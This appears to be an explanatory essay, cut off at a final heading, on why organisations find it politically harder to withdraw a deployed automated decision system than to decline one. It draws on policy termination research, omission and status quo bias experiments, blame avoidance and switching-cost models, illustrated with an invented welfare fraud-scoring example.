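# Why withdrawing a deployed AI system is politically harder than never deploying it

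## What withdrawal means and what the claimed asymmetry is

Organisations use automated decision systems to make or guide decisions about people, such as which benefit claims to investigate, which job applications to read and which streets to patrol. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) defines an automated decision system as a technical system designed to help or replace human decision making. One type, the risk-scoring tool, ranks people or places by the estimated chance of a bad outcome, such as fraud or a new offence. When a system does harm, its owner can stop using it, which leaves the owner in roughly the position of an organisation that never adopted it. The claimed asymmetry is that stopping is nevertheless much harder politically than never starting.

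In an invented example, investigators at a welfare office work from tip-offs and spot checks. Each year they open 800 cases, confirm fraud in 200 and recover $1.5 million. A vendor offers a risk-scoring tool that would rank every claim by its estimated chance of fraud, and correctly forecasts that investigators using it would open 2,000 cases a year, confirm fraud in 400 and recover $3 million. The office stops a household's payments while its case is open. The tool would therefore bring in an extra $1.5 million a year, but it would also cut off 1,600 honest households a year instead of 600. After looking at these numbers, the director declines the tool, and hardly anyone outside the office hears about the decision.

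Suppose the previous director had accepted the offer, and the present one inherits the tool after three years of use. The numbers are the same, but the extra money is now in the budget, the vendor has a contract, and most of the investigators who knew how to work from tip-offs have left. Removing the tool would start a fight, even though it would take the office back to the same 800 cases and 600 wrongly stopped households that a refusal would have given.

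Government agencies have made both decisions. Redden and colleagues record that in 2015 New Zealand's government decided not to use a model to predict which children were at risk of abuse, and Michigan's unemployment agency stopped using its automated fraud assessment system after two years.

### The terms

Non-deployment is a decision not to put a proposed system into use, as when the first director declines. Withdrawal is a decision to stop using a deployed system. Suspension is a stop that is meant to be temporary, as when the office switches the tool off for two months while auditors examine it. Repair means changing the system to reduce its harm while keeping it in use. For instance, the office might keep paying households until an investigator has confirmed the fraud. Rollback is withdrawal plus a return to an earlier version or way of working, here the tip-offs and spot checks.

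The political asymmetry is between systems that were deployed and systems that never were, but researchers often group cases differently. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) uses "abandonment" for both the decision not to build a proposed system and the decision to stop using a finished one, whether it runs on hand-coded rules or machine learning. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) separates non-development (never building the system) from abandonment (ceasing to build or use it), so a half-built system that never went live counts as abandoned. The cases in either study need to be re-sorted by whether the system was deployed before their figures can be used to assess the asymmetry.

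The categories also overlap. Chappidi and Singh excluded many candidate cases because the system had not fully gone away. Malta stopped a video-surveillance programme called Safe City but appointed a new board to oversee it some years later, so the apparent withdrawal was closer to a suspension. HireVue removed facial analysis from its algorithm for screening job applicants but kept the algorithm, which is repair. Repair also affects when withdrawal happens, since many of the owners Johnson and colleagues studied tried to fix their systems before giving them up.

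Rollback is the most demanding form of withdrawal because there has to be something to go back to. When an algorithm in Arkansas cut the hours of home care that Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, would pay for, one beneficiary wrote to ask the state to turn it off and bring back human assessment. Getting that done took three years and a court ruling. Johnson and colleagues report that when courts struck down algorithms of this kind, officials scrambled to create a new process and train people to carry it out.

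Even a clean rollback does not quite restore the earlier state. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) uses its title term for what remains after a system is gone: old scores treated as facts in case files, routines that staff built around the software, and the loss of skills they stopped using while it did the work. These mechanisms are plausible, but the evidence for them is uneven. *AI Debris* cites Amazon's discontinued hiring tool as an example, but acknowledges that no independently verified account shows how the tool affected the company's later hiring. The welfare office still ends in a similar place after withdrawal, though not an identical one.

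### How action and inaction change places

Psychologists call a harmful act a commission and a harmful failure to act an omission. In *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) asked people to judge pairs of stories with the same intentions, knowledge and results, where one story involved a commission and the other an omission. In one pair, a tennis player wants his opponent to eat a salad dressing that will make him ill. He either recommends the dressing or watches the opponent order it and keeps quiet. Many participants judged the recommendation worse. This tendency to judge harm done by acting as worse than equal harm done by not acting is called omission bias. *Omission bias*, a later replication with 313 participants, found it again.

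The distinction between harmful acts and harmful omissions is often sensible. Spranca and colleagues note that people may fail to act out of ignorance, whereas harmful acts usually involve more effort and worse motives. They object that people still apply the distinction when those differences are absent. A welfare director who turns down a proposed tool may never have read its error forecast, but one who leaves the tool running after three years of reports on wrongly stopped payments can hardly claim ignorance.

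Omission bias, the preference for inaction, first hinders adopting the tool and later hinders removing it, because deployment changes what counts as doing nothing. Before deployment, inaction means no tool, and the people who would have gained from the extra $1.5 million are unknown because nobody has yet decided how to spend it. After deployment, inaction means the tool stays, and removing it creates identifiable losers: the vendor, the staff who run the tool, and whichever programme the money now pays for. The wrongly stopped households do not know one another, and many do not know that a score picked them out. Johnson and colleagues found that this kind of unawareness made abandonment take longer.

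Loss aversion, the habit of giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size, shows how this can happen without any change of values. Baron and Ritov (1994), in *Reference points and omission bias*, describe the mechanism: people take the result of doing nothing as their reference point and see the alternative as a gain in one respect and a loss in another. Let R be the value the director places on the extra recoveries and H the badness of the extra 1,000 wrongly stopped households, and let losses count λ times as much as gains, with λ greater than 1. Before deployment, adopting the tool gains R and loses H, so the director adopts only if R > λH. After deployment, removing it gains H and loses R, so the director removes it only if H > λR. If λ is 2, then whenever R is more than half of H and less than twice H, the director will neither adopt the tool nor remove it. Inside that band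 the office's history settles the question, and the merits do not. (Organised interests and officials' fear of blame could produce the same pattern with no bias in anyone's judgement.)

The welfare office example leaves unclear whether people prefer inaction or the present state of affairs. The second preference is called status quo bias, and in most situations the two go together. Ritov and Baron separated them in *Status-quo and omission biases*, using scenarios in which things would change unless somebody acted. Participants still preferred inaction. Ritov and Baron concluded that apparent attachment to the status quo is at least partly a bias toward omission, though their 1994 experiments did find some attachment that did not depend on inaction. Both preferences normally favour keeping a deployed tool, but they would conflict if its authorisation lapsed unless somebody renewed it.

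Whether withdrawal counts as an act depends partly on how it is arranged. *Withdrawal Aversion and the Equivalence Test* (Wilkinson, Butcherine and Savulescu, 2019) points out that many ethicists and most legal systems class the withdrawal of medical treatment as an omission. Software leaves even more room for this classification. A director who cancels a vendor's contract mid-term has plainly acted, but one who lets the licence expire removes the same tool by not renewing it.

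Medicine also has the longest-running discussion of the gap between stopping and not starting. In *A costly separation between withdrawing and withholding treatment in intensive care* (2019), Wilkinson and Savulescu write that doctors accept scarce resources as a reason to withhold intensive care but not as a reason to withdraw it. They describe a hypothetical infant born at 23 weeks with a 40% chance of survival. Her doctors would have agreed not to resuscitate her if her parents had asked in time. When the parents ask to stop treatment a week later, her chance of survival is unchanged, but the doctors refuse. Wilkinson and colleagues call a nonrational preference for withholding treatment over withdrawing it "withdrawal aversion". They argue that it harms patients, because some stay on treatment that does them no good and others never get a trial of treatment because their doctors expect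 to find it hard to stop.

They also offer two tests that carry over easily. In the equivalence test, a doctor imagines a new patient who is identical to the present one except that treatment has not begun. The director can likewise imagine a neighbouring office with the same caseload and staff but no tool, and consider whether to advise it to buy one. In the "if I'd only known" test, the director considers whether the office would have accepted the tool three years ago had it known what it knows now. A director who answers no to both and still keeps the tool should give some further reason.

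### The claim in three parts

"Withdrawal is politically harder" runs together three statements, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence for the others.

One claim is that more people fight the removal of a system, and fight it harder, than would have fought a decision not to deploy it. A fair test would compare lobbying, lawsuits, votes or experimental ratings of the two decisions for systems with similar benefits and harms. Quiet removals would count against the claim, as would refusals to deploy that provoke just as much anger. Quiet removals certainly happen. Johnson and colleagues describe algorithms that their owners dropped within hours of harm being discovered, and found stand-alone products such as chatbots much easier to abandon than algorithms embedded in bureaucratic decisions. The claim, if true, probably applies mainly to systems that other work has come to depend on.

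The statement about frequency and timing, that owners withdraw systems less often or later than the harm warrants, is harder to test because it requires a standard for when harm warrants withdrawal. A low rate of withdrawal proves little by itself. Organisations presumably adopt the proposals that look best, so the systems in use ought to be better on average than the ones they turned down, and a sensible organisation would remove few of them. Chappidi and Singh found that fewer than 5% of the entries in a large public repository of AI incidents and controversies involved abandonment, but some of those incidents may have called only for repair. There is also no rate of refusal to compare with that figure, because systems that nobody built leave few records. It would help to measure the time between the date when an owner knew, or could easily have known, that a system did more harm than good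 and the date when its use ended. Short gaps would count against the statement, as would a good number of cases in which owners under pressure removed systems that were doing more good than harm.

The remaining statement, that new facts do not justify the difference, is the one that makes the asymmetry a fault and the one most open to dispute. In *Withdrawing and withholding treatment are not always morally equivalent*, McGee and Carter reject the general rule of equivalence even for medicine. Wilkinson and colleagues defend the rule, but only where all else is equal, and they list circumstances in which it is not: the patient's outlook has changed, the patient or family objects more to stopping than to not starting, the patient has come to own the device, or removing it would mean invading the body. The change of outlook has a close parallel in software, since an office learns things from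 three years of use that it could not have forecast. But such evidence does not inherently favour keeping the tool. Wilkinson and colleagues observe that better information will often favour withdrawing a treatment over withholding it, because the doctor who stops is less uncertain about what would have followed.

Reliance is the other candidate. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) proposes a check for people who oppose changing a quantity in either direction. Suppose the tool scores half of all claims, and the director would neither extend it to three-quarters nor cut it to a quarter. The director then has to explain why half is right, or we may suspect status quo bias. Transition costs are an acceptable explanation. In the paper's example, the United States may have reason to keep its old units of measurement even if the metric system is better. Bostrom and Ord add that people easily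 overstate these costs, which occur once, while the gains from a better arrangement continue.

This shows which of the welfare office's losses are new. Refusing the system at the outset would have forgone the same $1.5 million a year, so losing that money cannot explain why removal should be harder to justify than refusal. The new losses are the cost of hiring and retraining investigators and the cost of breaking commitments the city has since made with the money. If offices with trained staff and few such commitments gave up their tools as readily as they turned down new ones, that would count against the third statement, because reliance would account for the whole difference. If those offices were still more reluctant to give up tools than to turn down new ones, reliance could not be the reason.

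## Theory: interests, blame and the cost of reversing

In the 1970s political scientists began to study why governments so seldom end what they have started. They call the deliberate ending of a government function, organisation, policy or programme "termination", and withdrawing an automated decision system is a small instance of it. In *Policy Termination as a Political Process* (1976), Eugene Bardach treated termination as a special case of adoption, in which the struggle is over adopting a policy that stops another one. That alone makes a tool somewhat harder to remove than to keep out. Critics can keep a new tool out by preventing its supporters from winning approval, but to remove it later they have to win approval themselves, often from the same ministers and budget committee.

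### Obstacles to ending a policy

*A theory of termination in the policy process* (deLeon, 1977) gives six reasons why policies and public organisations last so long. Intellectual reluctance is people's dislike of thinking about the failure or end of something they have built. Institutional permanence means that founders design organisations to outlast them. Dynamic conservatism is the tendency of organisations to adapt in order to survive. For example, an American charity founded to fight polio took up birth defects after the vaccines arrived. Anti-termination coalitions unite insiders and outsiders who have something to lose. Legal obstacles include contracts, employment protection and rights to a hearing. High start-up costs arise because ending one policy usually means building another, which takes money and political effort that nobody has set aside.

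The invented welfare office with the fraud-scoring tool would face most of these obstacles. The director who bought the tool does not want to call it a mistake, the vendor offers to retune it, the contract has two years to run, and going back to tip-offs means hiring investigators. But the list is too flexible as an explanation, because it does not rank the obstacles, and with six to choose from a researcher can nearly always find one that fits a policy that survived. There is also little evidence on what termination leads to. APPAM's *An Exploration of Policy and Program Termination*, a panel organised by an American association of policy researchers, started from the complaint that nobody had examined the consequences systematically. It was unclear whether termination usually ends a government function, changes how officials carry it out or only threatens it symbolically.

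Termination may also be more common than the theory implies. Glor (2023) followed all 183 innovations that the government of Saskatchewan, a Canadian province, introduced between 1971 and 1982. By 2021, 67.8% of them had ended. If they ended at a steady rate, that would be a little over 2% of the remaining innovations each year. Someone watching for only a few years would think the innovations were permanent, even though most ended within half a century.

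A different objection, made in *The Dynamics of Policy Change*, is that most new policies replace old ones and most terminations lead to a successor. In *Political Learning from Rare Events*, Carpenter and Lewis (2004) describe how Congress abolished the Federal Home Loan Bank Board in 1989, after the American savings and loan crisis, and divided its regulatory duties among two new bodies and a restructured old one. Much the same happens with software, because the work continues after a tool is withdrawn. DeLeon's *Public policy termination* separates government functions from the organisations and programmes that carry them out, and a welfare office that drops its scoring tool still has to look for fraud. Critics of a deployed tool therefore have to say what will replace it, while critics of a proposed tool do not, because the office can continue with what it already does.

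When governments end programmes, evidence of poor performance is often not the main reason. In *Policy Evaluation and Program Termination*, deLeon (1982) judged political ideology a more important rationale than cost or inefficiency. Carpenter and Lewis's account of the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science and technology, fits that judgement. A new Republican majority eliminated the office in 1995 and presented this as a way to save money, but many Republicans resented the office's expansion into areas such as health care. In *Afterward*, deLeon (1997) still found termination difficult, especially when unlikely allies join forces out of self-interest to prevent it.

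In 1977 he proposed giving agencies internal incentives to evaluate their own programmes and end the deficient ones. Agencies' existing incentives usually favour keeping programmes. For example, a director who removes the scoring tool saves a thousand honest households from having a payment stopped, but loses $1.5 million from the budget.

### Concentrated gains and scattered harms

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why a smaller gain can prevail politically over a larger harm. People in a large group who share an interest may each do best to leave its defence to the others, since they benefit either way. In a small group each member has more at stake and notices when another fails to contribute. Large groups therefore tend to stay unorganised unless somebody offers members a private benefit for joining, which Olson called a selective incentive.

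Suppose a scoring tool does €15 million of harm a year, spread evenly over 30,000 people, so that each loses €500. If a complaint costs €600 in advice, travel and missed work, nobody complains, even if they are certain to win the €500 back. One agency and one vendor share a gain of €10 million from the tool and could rationally spend almost all of it to keep the tool in use. Only the tool's defenders speak about it in public, even though it does €5 million more harm than good every year.

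If the same €15 million loss fell on 3,000 people, each would lose €5,000 and come out €4,400 ahead by complaining. The agency would then face 3,000 complaints, although the total harm would be the same. Pooling their claims would also help the original 30,000. A lawyer who could handle all the claims at €100 each would spend €3 million to recover €15 million. But if a campaign would end the tool's use for everyone, each household would still have a reason to leave the work to the others.

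James Q. Wilson named two of these patterns in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980). Buying the scoring tool is an example of client politics, in which a few people benefit and many bear the burden. Removing it is entrepreneurial politics, in which many would benefit and a few would bear the burden. It is called entrepreneurial because someone, such as a journalist, a legislator or a lawyer with a test case, has to take up the cause of people who will not organise themselves.

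The main problem with treating Olson's logic as a law is that scattered groups sometimes win. Congress deregulated American air travel in 1978 over the opposition of most large airlines, and the agency that had set their fares and routes later closed. Scattered groups can also form lasting organisations. *When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson 1993) gives the example of the American Association of Retired Persons, which sold health insurance to older people whose public cover was inadequate. The insurance gave them a private reason to join, and the association grew into a lobby for the elderly unmatched in other countries.

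Concentrated interests alone would explain why a bad system is deployed and why it stays, but not why withdrawing it is harder than keeping it out. The vendor and the agency want their €10 million as much before deployment as after it, and the 30,000 are just as quiet at both stages.

Competition among vendors explains part of the difference. Suppose the vendor's share is €5 million and five equally placed companies are bidding. Each has a one-in-five chance of winning, so it expects to gain €1 million if the agency is persuaded to buy a tool, and it would rather the other four did the persuading. Once the agency signs, one company has €5 million to defend and can't leave the lobbying to its rivals. The rest of the difference must come from groups that deployment itself creates or strengthens.

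### How programmes create defenders and opponents

Political scientists call the effect of an existing policy on later politics "policy feedback". Pierson distinguishes two ways it affects organised groups. A policy's benefits are "spoils" that give the beneficiaries an incentive to mobilise for more. A policy can also give groups resources, such as money, legal authority or access to decision makers, which make mobilising easier.

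Pierson's example of an incentive is the pensions that the United States paid to Civil War veterans. He takes it from the sociologist Theda Skocpol, who found that veterans organised and demanded better benefits after the legislature had made the first pensions more generous. His example of a resource comes from Sweden, where the state put trade unions in charge of unemployment funds, which gave workers a strong reason to join a union. Union membership rose faster in countries with this arrangement and settled at a higher level. Even Olson's book contains a case of feedback, and Pierson quotes its remark that the Farm Bureau, a powerful American farm lobby, "was created by the government".

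Dependence is the mechanism that applies most directly to software. Pierson notes that interventionist policies can come to rely on information and skilled staff that outside groups control, which gives those groups more influence over policy. A vendor that has run a scoring tool for three years knows which data the tool uses, why engineers changed a threshold and what would break if the tool were removed. When the director wants to know what removal would cost, the vendor may be the only party able to estimate it.

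Deployment also leads people outside the dispute to make commitments that depend on the system. A city hires teachers with the money the tool recovers, and a software company builds a payments system that requires a score for every claim. Neither the teachers nor the company helped decide to buy the tool, but both now have something to lose if it is removed. This effect, usually called lock-in, makes alternatives harder to adopt than they once were, even when nobody lobbies to keep the original choice.

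Feedback can also work against a policy. Pierson himself describes how American regulation of the late 1960s and early 1970s produced organised opponents. The new statutes applied across many industries rather than one at a time, so executives who had never worked together discovered common interests and formed or revived organisations to defend them. Patashnik, in *Limiting Policy Backlash*, also stresses that policies themselves sometimes generate backlash. Daugbjerg and Bazzan, in *When negative feedback becomes self-undermining*, trace how such feedback can lead to the termination of environmental regulations.

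A programme can also lose supporters over time. Grace Skogstad (2017) studied the European Union's support for biofuels, which farmers, manufacturers and environmental groups all backed at first. As the effects on land use and food prices became clearer, some of these supporters turned against the policy. The EU reduced its support but did not end it.

How often feedback protects a policy is an empirical question that the early literature did not settle. Pierson called the evidence on interest groups illustrative and wrote that researchers did not know how common the effects were. In *When and How New Policy Creates New Politics*, Jacobs and Mettler examined American opinion on the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. They argued that feedback effects do not always occur and that other forces may offset them.

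How hard it is to withdraw a scoring tool probably depends largely on whether the people it harms can find one another. The American executives knew which statute was costing them money. Claimants who do not know that a score picked them out do not know what to oppose, while the vendor knows which contract it would lose. This gives the tool's defenders an early advantage, though one leaked document could remove it.

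### Blame

An official who doesn't care about the vendor or the budget may still keep a harmful tool to avoid blame. Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued that politicians want to avoid blame for unpopular actions more than they want credit for popular ones. He traced this to voters' negativity bias, which makes them react more strongly to real or potential losses than to gains. A politician who doesn't share this bias can still act as though losses counted for more, because voters react that way.

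Suppose a minister removes the scoring tool in March, and in May a newspaper reports a large benefit fraud. The tool might have missed it too, but opponents can now link the fraud to a dated decision that the minister signed. If the minister leaves the tool running, honest households go on losing payments, but the minister can blame whoever signed the contract.

The minister can try several of Weaver's strategies for avoiding blame, such as keeping the tool off the agenda, passing the decision to a review panel or making the vendor a scapegoat. Another, which Weaver called jumping on the bandwagon, is to abandon a position once it has become unpopular. Fear of blame therefore discourages ministers from withdrawing a system whose harms are obscure, but once the tool itself becomes the scandal, the same fear can lead them to withdraw it within days.

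In *Negative Voters*, Lockwood and Rockey (2020) used a mathematical model of elections to derive a related result, that party platforms become rigid and move closer together when voters are loss-averse about policy. If that is right, a new government may keep the AI system its predecessor deployed, because both parties have reason to stay near existing policy.

The best evidence against this account comes from *Risky business* (Lee, Jensen and colleagues, 2020), which tests the premise about voters. The study compared legislative changes to old-age pensions and unemployment protection in Britain from 1946 to 2014 and in Denmark from 1957 to 2014 with polls of support for the government. Support generally fell after cutbacks and rose after expansions, except for Danish unemployment benefits. The two effects were about the same size. In years with both, the expansion cancelled the loss of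 support or turned it into a net gain.

Lee and colleagues conclude only that negativity bias does not pass straight into voting intentions, not that it is a myth. Their finding weakens the case that withdrawal must be electorally dangerous, and it suggests that a minister could offset the loss by announcing something popular alongside the removal. Pensions are an imperfect guide to software, however, because millions of people know what their pension is, while few voters could name a scoring tool. Officials may also keep fearing a punishment that voters rarely deliver, and their decisions depend on that fear rather than on the actual risk.

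### Control after a technology has spread

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that society can easily change a technology while it is new, but cannot yet foresee the need. By the time the need is clear, change has become slow and expensive. This problem is known as the Collingridge dilemma. He attributed the later difficulty to entrenchment, in which other technologies and ways of working adapt to the new one until it can't be changed without changing them too.

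An AI system can become entrenched without anyone acting in bad faith or any vendor protecting a contract. Suppose that each year two more of the welfare office's systems start to use the fraud score, and that rebuilding each of them without it would cost €500,000. The cost of removing the score then rises by €1 million a year, reaching €4 million after four years, even though each team made a sensible choice for its own system. As one would expect from this, Johnson and colleagues found that owners gave up stand-alone chatbots far more easily than algorithms embedded in bureaucratic decisions.

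Lead in petrol, one of Collingridge's own cases, shows where the dilemma is too simple. Refiners and car makers had designed fuels and engines around each other, so removing the lead was a large job. But ignorance was only part of the early problem. Physicians, including Alice Hamilton, warned of the danger in 1925, about two years after leaded petrol went on sale, and the industry prevailed. Control was still possible later, although entrenchment delayed it by decades and made it more expensive. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

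Collingridge advised preferring technologies that remain easy to correct and considering, when first choosing a technology, how hard an error would be to correct. This assumes that someone can estimate how hard a technology will be to withdraw before it is deployed.

### When keeping a bad system is reasonable

Suppose that nobody lobbies, dodges blame or misjudges anything. A system costs €6 million to set up and runs for five years, then retires at no further cost. Removing it earlier costs €4 million. A euro in the fifth year counts as much as a euro today. Let b be the system's yearly net benefit after subtracting harms to the public.

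An office without the system should adopt it only if 5b exceeds €6 million, so b must exceed €1.2 million a year. An office that has just installed the system loses 5b and pays the €4 million if it removes it, so it should do so only if b is below −€0.8 million a year. If b is between those two values, an office without the system should stay without it and an office with the system should keep it, even though both face the same yearly benefits and harms.

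The €6 million should not affect the second decision, because the office cannot get it back. Keeping the system because it cost €6 million is the sunk-cost fallacy, but the €4 million cost of removing it is a legitimate reason to keep it. The threshold for removal also rises as the system's remaining time shrinks. With two years left, the office should remove the system only if it loses more than €2 million a year, so if a director hesitates long enough, removal will no longer save money.

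*Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, shows that this gap widens when the future is uncertain. Acting now gives up the chance to learn more first, so an owner should require more than €1.2 million a year before entering and accept yearly losses of more than €0.8 million before leaving. Economists call the result hysteresis, which means that the present state depends on history even after the original reason for it has gone.

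A small calculation shows how much waiting can be worth. The system will lose €1 million in its first year while the vendor works on a repair. Over the remaining four years, it will yield €1 million a year if the repair succeeds or lose €3 million a year if it fails. The two outcomes are equally likely, and the office will know at the end of the first year whether the repair has worked.

- Leaving now costs €4 million.
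- Staying for all five years whatever happens costs €5 million on average.
- Staying for one year and leaving if the repair fails costs €1 million on average: the first year's loss of €1 million, plus an even chance of gaining €4 million or paying the €4 million exit cost.

Waiting is clearly the best plan, even though the system is expected to do more harm than good. But this holds only if the office actually stops using the system when the news is bad. If the director would find a new reason to keep it, the third plan turns into the second and becomes the most expensive choice. Waiting also has no value if nobody is collecting the evidence needed to decide.

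Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the underlying point about the environment in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). A society that preserves a wild valley can still develop it later, but it cannot undo the development. If better information is on the way, preservation has added value because it keeps both choices open, and a comparison of average benefits leaves that value out.

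This is an argument for caution before deploying a system that is hard to remove. Suppose there is a one in four chance that the system proves unusable at launch and must be withdrawn immediately. The buyer still pays €6 million, faces an average exit cost of €1 million and collects the benefits only three times in four. The system is worth buying if 3.75b exceeds €7 million, so b must be above roughly €1.87 million a year, compared with €1.2 million without that risk. An agency that cites exit costs when critics want a system removed should be able to show that it counted them when it bought the system. If withdrawal is easy to undo, Arrow and Fisher's reasoning gives little support to keeping the system, because an office that can switch it back on next month loses few options by switching it off.

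Carpenter and Lewis built a model of this sort for government agencies and tested it. In the model, a politician creates an agency without knowing how often it will fail or defy her. Incidents arrive rarely and at random, so she learns slowly. She adds up the losses they cause, subtracts the losses an average agency would have caused by then, and terminates the agency the first time the excess crosses a barrier. The best barrier for her is higher than the cost of termination, so she does best to tolerate some excess losses beyond that cost before ending the agency.

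The model implies that the risk of termination starts low, rises as evidence comes in and then falls. An older view, associated with Anthony Downs and Theodore Lowi, was that agencies are most at risk when they are new and become safer as they build a clientele. Using data on American federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997, Carpenter and Lewis found that the risk peaked about five years after an agency's creation. They also found that Congress and presidents were less likely, rather than more likely, to end agencies when the deficit was high. This makes sense if termination requires early spending on severance pay, relocation and concessions to the agency's supporters, and the savings may be small. In 1996 the Energy Secretary, Hazel O'Leary, told Congress that most of her department's programmes would continue even if Congress abolished the department. She had an interest in that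 conclusion, but she could cite a Congressional Budget Office study that put the savings from an earlier abolition plan at only $3.5 million.

Carpenter and Lewis acknowledge that shifting coalitions, rather than learning by politicians, could produce the peak at five years. The group that created an agency may protect it at first and then break up, leaving the agency vulnerable until it gains new supporters. Their model also assumes a single decision maker who can only keep an agency or terminate it. Most owners of software can also repair it, which should make them even slower to withdraw it.

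The harder objection to the rational case is that an office that waits a year for a repair imposes most of the year's loss on claimants, who did not choose to wait. The calculations above include harm to the public in b, but they don't show who bears it. Exit costs are also partly the owner's doing. If the office let its investigators go and signed a contract with a cancellation fee, the €4 million reflects those decisions, so it is a poor excuse for keeping the system, even though it is still a real cost.

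### Loss aversion with the same system

Loss aversion can keep a system in place when exit costs would not. Suppose a system produces €3 million in benefits and €4 million in harms each year, has five years left to run, and would cost €4 million to withdraw. A neutral judge withdraws it, because keeping it would lose €5 million over the five years. A judge who counts lost benefits double keeps it, because the lost benefits then count as €6 million a year against €4 million in avoided harms. The same judge would have refused the system before deployment, when the harms were the prospective loss.

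The weakness of this argument is that it depends on whose starting point the judge adopts. A household whose payments have stopped also experiences a loss. If the judge takes the household's view as well and doubles the harms, they come to €8 million against €6 million in benefits, and the system is withdrawn. Loss aversion therefore favours keeping the system only when decision makers treat the benefits as something people already have and the harms as part of the background. That may well be common, because the benefits appear as a line in the budget and the harms are scattered. *The never ending drug war* combines this kind of psychology with termination theory to explain why the American war on drugs had lasted 40 years. It concludes from earlier case studies that economic reasoning alone does not persuade politicians to end a policy, and it includes the perceived risks of ending the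 drug war among the obstacles.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

All these mechanisms can lead to the same outcome, a harmful system that stays in use. They differ in what would make it go.

| Mechanism | What it predicts that the others do not |
|---|---|
| Approval rules | Resistance drops when the system lapses unless somebody renews it, as under a sunset clause, even if gains, harms and costs stay the same |
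| Concentrated interests | The same total harm leads to withdrawal more often when it falls on fewer people |
| Policy feedback | Groups that took no part in the decision to adopt appear in the fight over removal, on either side |
| Blame avoidance | Withdrawal follows publicity more closely than it follows harm, and officials who did not approve the system drop it more readily |
| Entrenchment | Resistance grows with the number of other systems that use the output, even where no vendor profits |
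| Switching costs and waiting | Reluctance disappears when somebody else pays the exit cost and no useful evidence is due |
| Loss aversion | Reluctance persists in people who have no stake, face no blame and would pay nothing to leave |

Several of these conditions often change together. An older system usually has more dependent systems, a better-connected vendor and more officials who have defended it in public, so it is hard to tell from its age alone why it survives. Changes of government are hard to interpret for the same reason. Carpenter and Lewis cite earlier work by Lewis in which agencies were terminated more often after political turnover. Fear of blame would produce that pattern, since a newcomer can end a predecessor's agency without admitting a mistake. Ideology, which deLeon claims matters most, would produce it too, since a newcomer is also more likely to dislike what the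 agency does. A cleaner comparison would test whether officials who succeed a colleague from their own party also withdraw systems more readily than the people who bought them.

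## Experiments on stopping versus never starting

Lobbying, fear of blame and exit costs all work through people who stand to lose something. Loss aversion and omission bias should also appear in people with no stake in the decision. Psychologists study such people in experiments, where participants usually read a short story and judge what someone in it did or ought to do. If participants judge it worse to stop something than never to start it, personal interests such as a vendor's contract or a minister's career cannot be the reason.

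Few experiments directly compare stopping something with never starting it. The best-known related experiments compare acting with doing nothing, so they are relevant to withdrawal only if people see withdrawing a system as acting and keeping it as doing nothing.

### Blame for acts and for omissions

In the first experiment by Spranca and colleagues, 57 students read the story of the tennis player and the salad dressing, and another about a witness to a car accident. The witness wants to protect the driver who caused it, so she either tells the police that the other driver was at fault or says nothing. In each story, about two-thirds of the students rated the harmful omission as less bad than the harmful act (65% for the tennis player and 68% for the witness). Only one student rated an omission as worse. Most of those who saw a difference in the tennis story said that the player who kept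 quiet had done less to cause his opponent's illness.

These stories measure blame for people with bad motives, which most officials do not have. Another experiment in the same paper is closer to a policy decision. Its 48 participants considered an infection with a 20% chance of causing permanent brain damage and a treatment that would prevent this but had a 15% chance of causing the same damage. In half of the cases the two risks were swapped. Participants rated each option from −100 to 100 as a physician, as a patient and as a public health official choosing for many patients. Across the cases, they rated doing nothing 16 points higher than treating. The gap was 23 points when they answered as the official and 11 as the physician, although that difference could be due to chance.

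Yet when treatment was the safer option, participants preferred doing nothing in only 19 of 144 comparisons. They were biased against treatment but usually still preferred it. A bias of this size would tip close decisions about withdrawing an AI system, but it would seldom keep a system in use that was plainly doing more harm than good.

Critics suspected that the effect depended on showing people the act and the omission side by side. In their replication with 313 participants, *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) therefore gave each person only one ending per story. Participants still judged the harmful act more immoral than the omission, by a little under half a standard deviation. They also thought that the person who acted had intended the harm more, although both versions of each story describe the same aim, so some of the extra blame may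 come from guesses about motive. Newspaper readers could make similar guesses about a minister who removes a fraud tool shortly before a large fraud comes to light.

People are thought to regret a harmful act more than a harmful omission, and this is a common explanation for inaction. But participants in a study by Jamison and colleagues expected more regret from the characters who had kept quiet. The result may not carry over to officials, because someone trying to harm a rival, as these characters were, may only regret not having done more.

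*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, a 2022 meta-analysis of 21 samples from 13 articles, estimated the average effect at 0.45 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77). The data showed some signs of publication bias, meaning that studies with positive results were more likely to be published, but the effect survived most corrections for it. An earlier analysis that Yeung presented in *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality*, also of 21 samples from 13 articles, put the effect at 0.80. With so few studies, the estimate evidently depends a good deal on how the analyst combines them.

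The 2022 analysis also found weaker effects for decisions than for judgements of morality and blame. This would fit the explanation DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban (2011) give in *The Omission Strategy*, that people choose omissions because they expect others to judge omissions less harshly. In one of their experiments, players divided money and could let a selfish split take effect by doing nothing. They did so more often when a third person had the power to punish them. *Is there an omission effect in prosocial behavior?* recounts that experiment and reports a separate laboratory test in which people were no less generous when generosity required an act. Together, these results suggest that an official may have little trouble switching a tool off when deciding in private, but may hesitate with an audience. That is close to Weaver's account of blame avoidance, except that the punishment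 officials fear has some basis in how observers judge.

It is less clear whether observers would blame removing a tool more than keeping it. Baron and Ritov (2004), in *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*, concluded that omission bias depends largely on whether someone causes harm directly or indirectly, and much less on whether they physically act. A welfare office that keeps the tool directly harms the honest households whose payments it stops, whereas if it removes the tool and misses a fraud, the fraudster causes the loss. On this reading, omission bias might even favour withdrawal. Baron and Ritov also found that some participants had the opposite bias, toward action. They argued that omission bias would deserve concern even if only a substantial minority had it, which is reasonable where a minority can block a decision.

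### Attachment to the present arrangement

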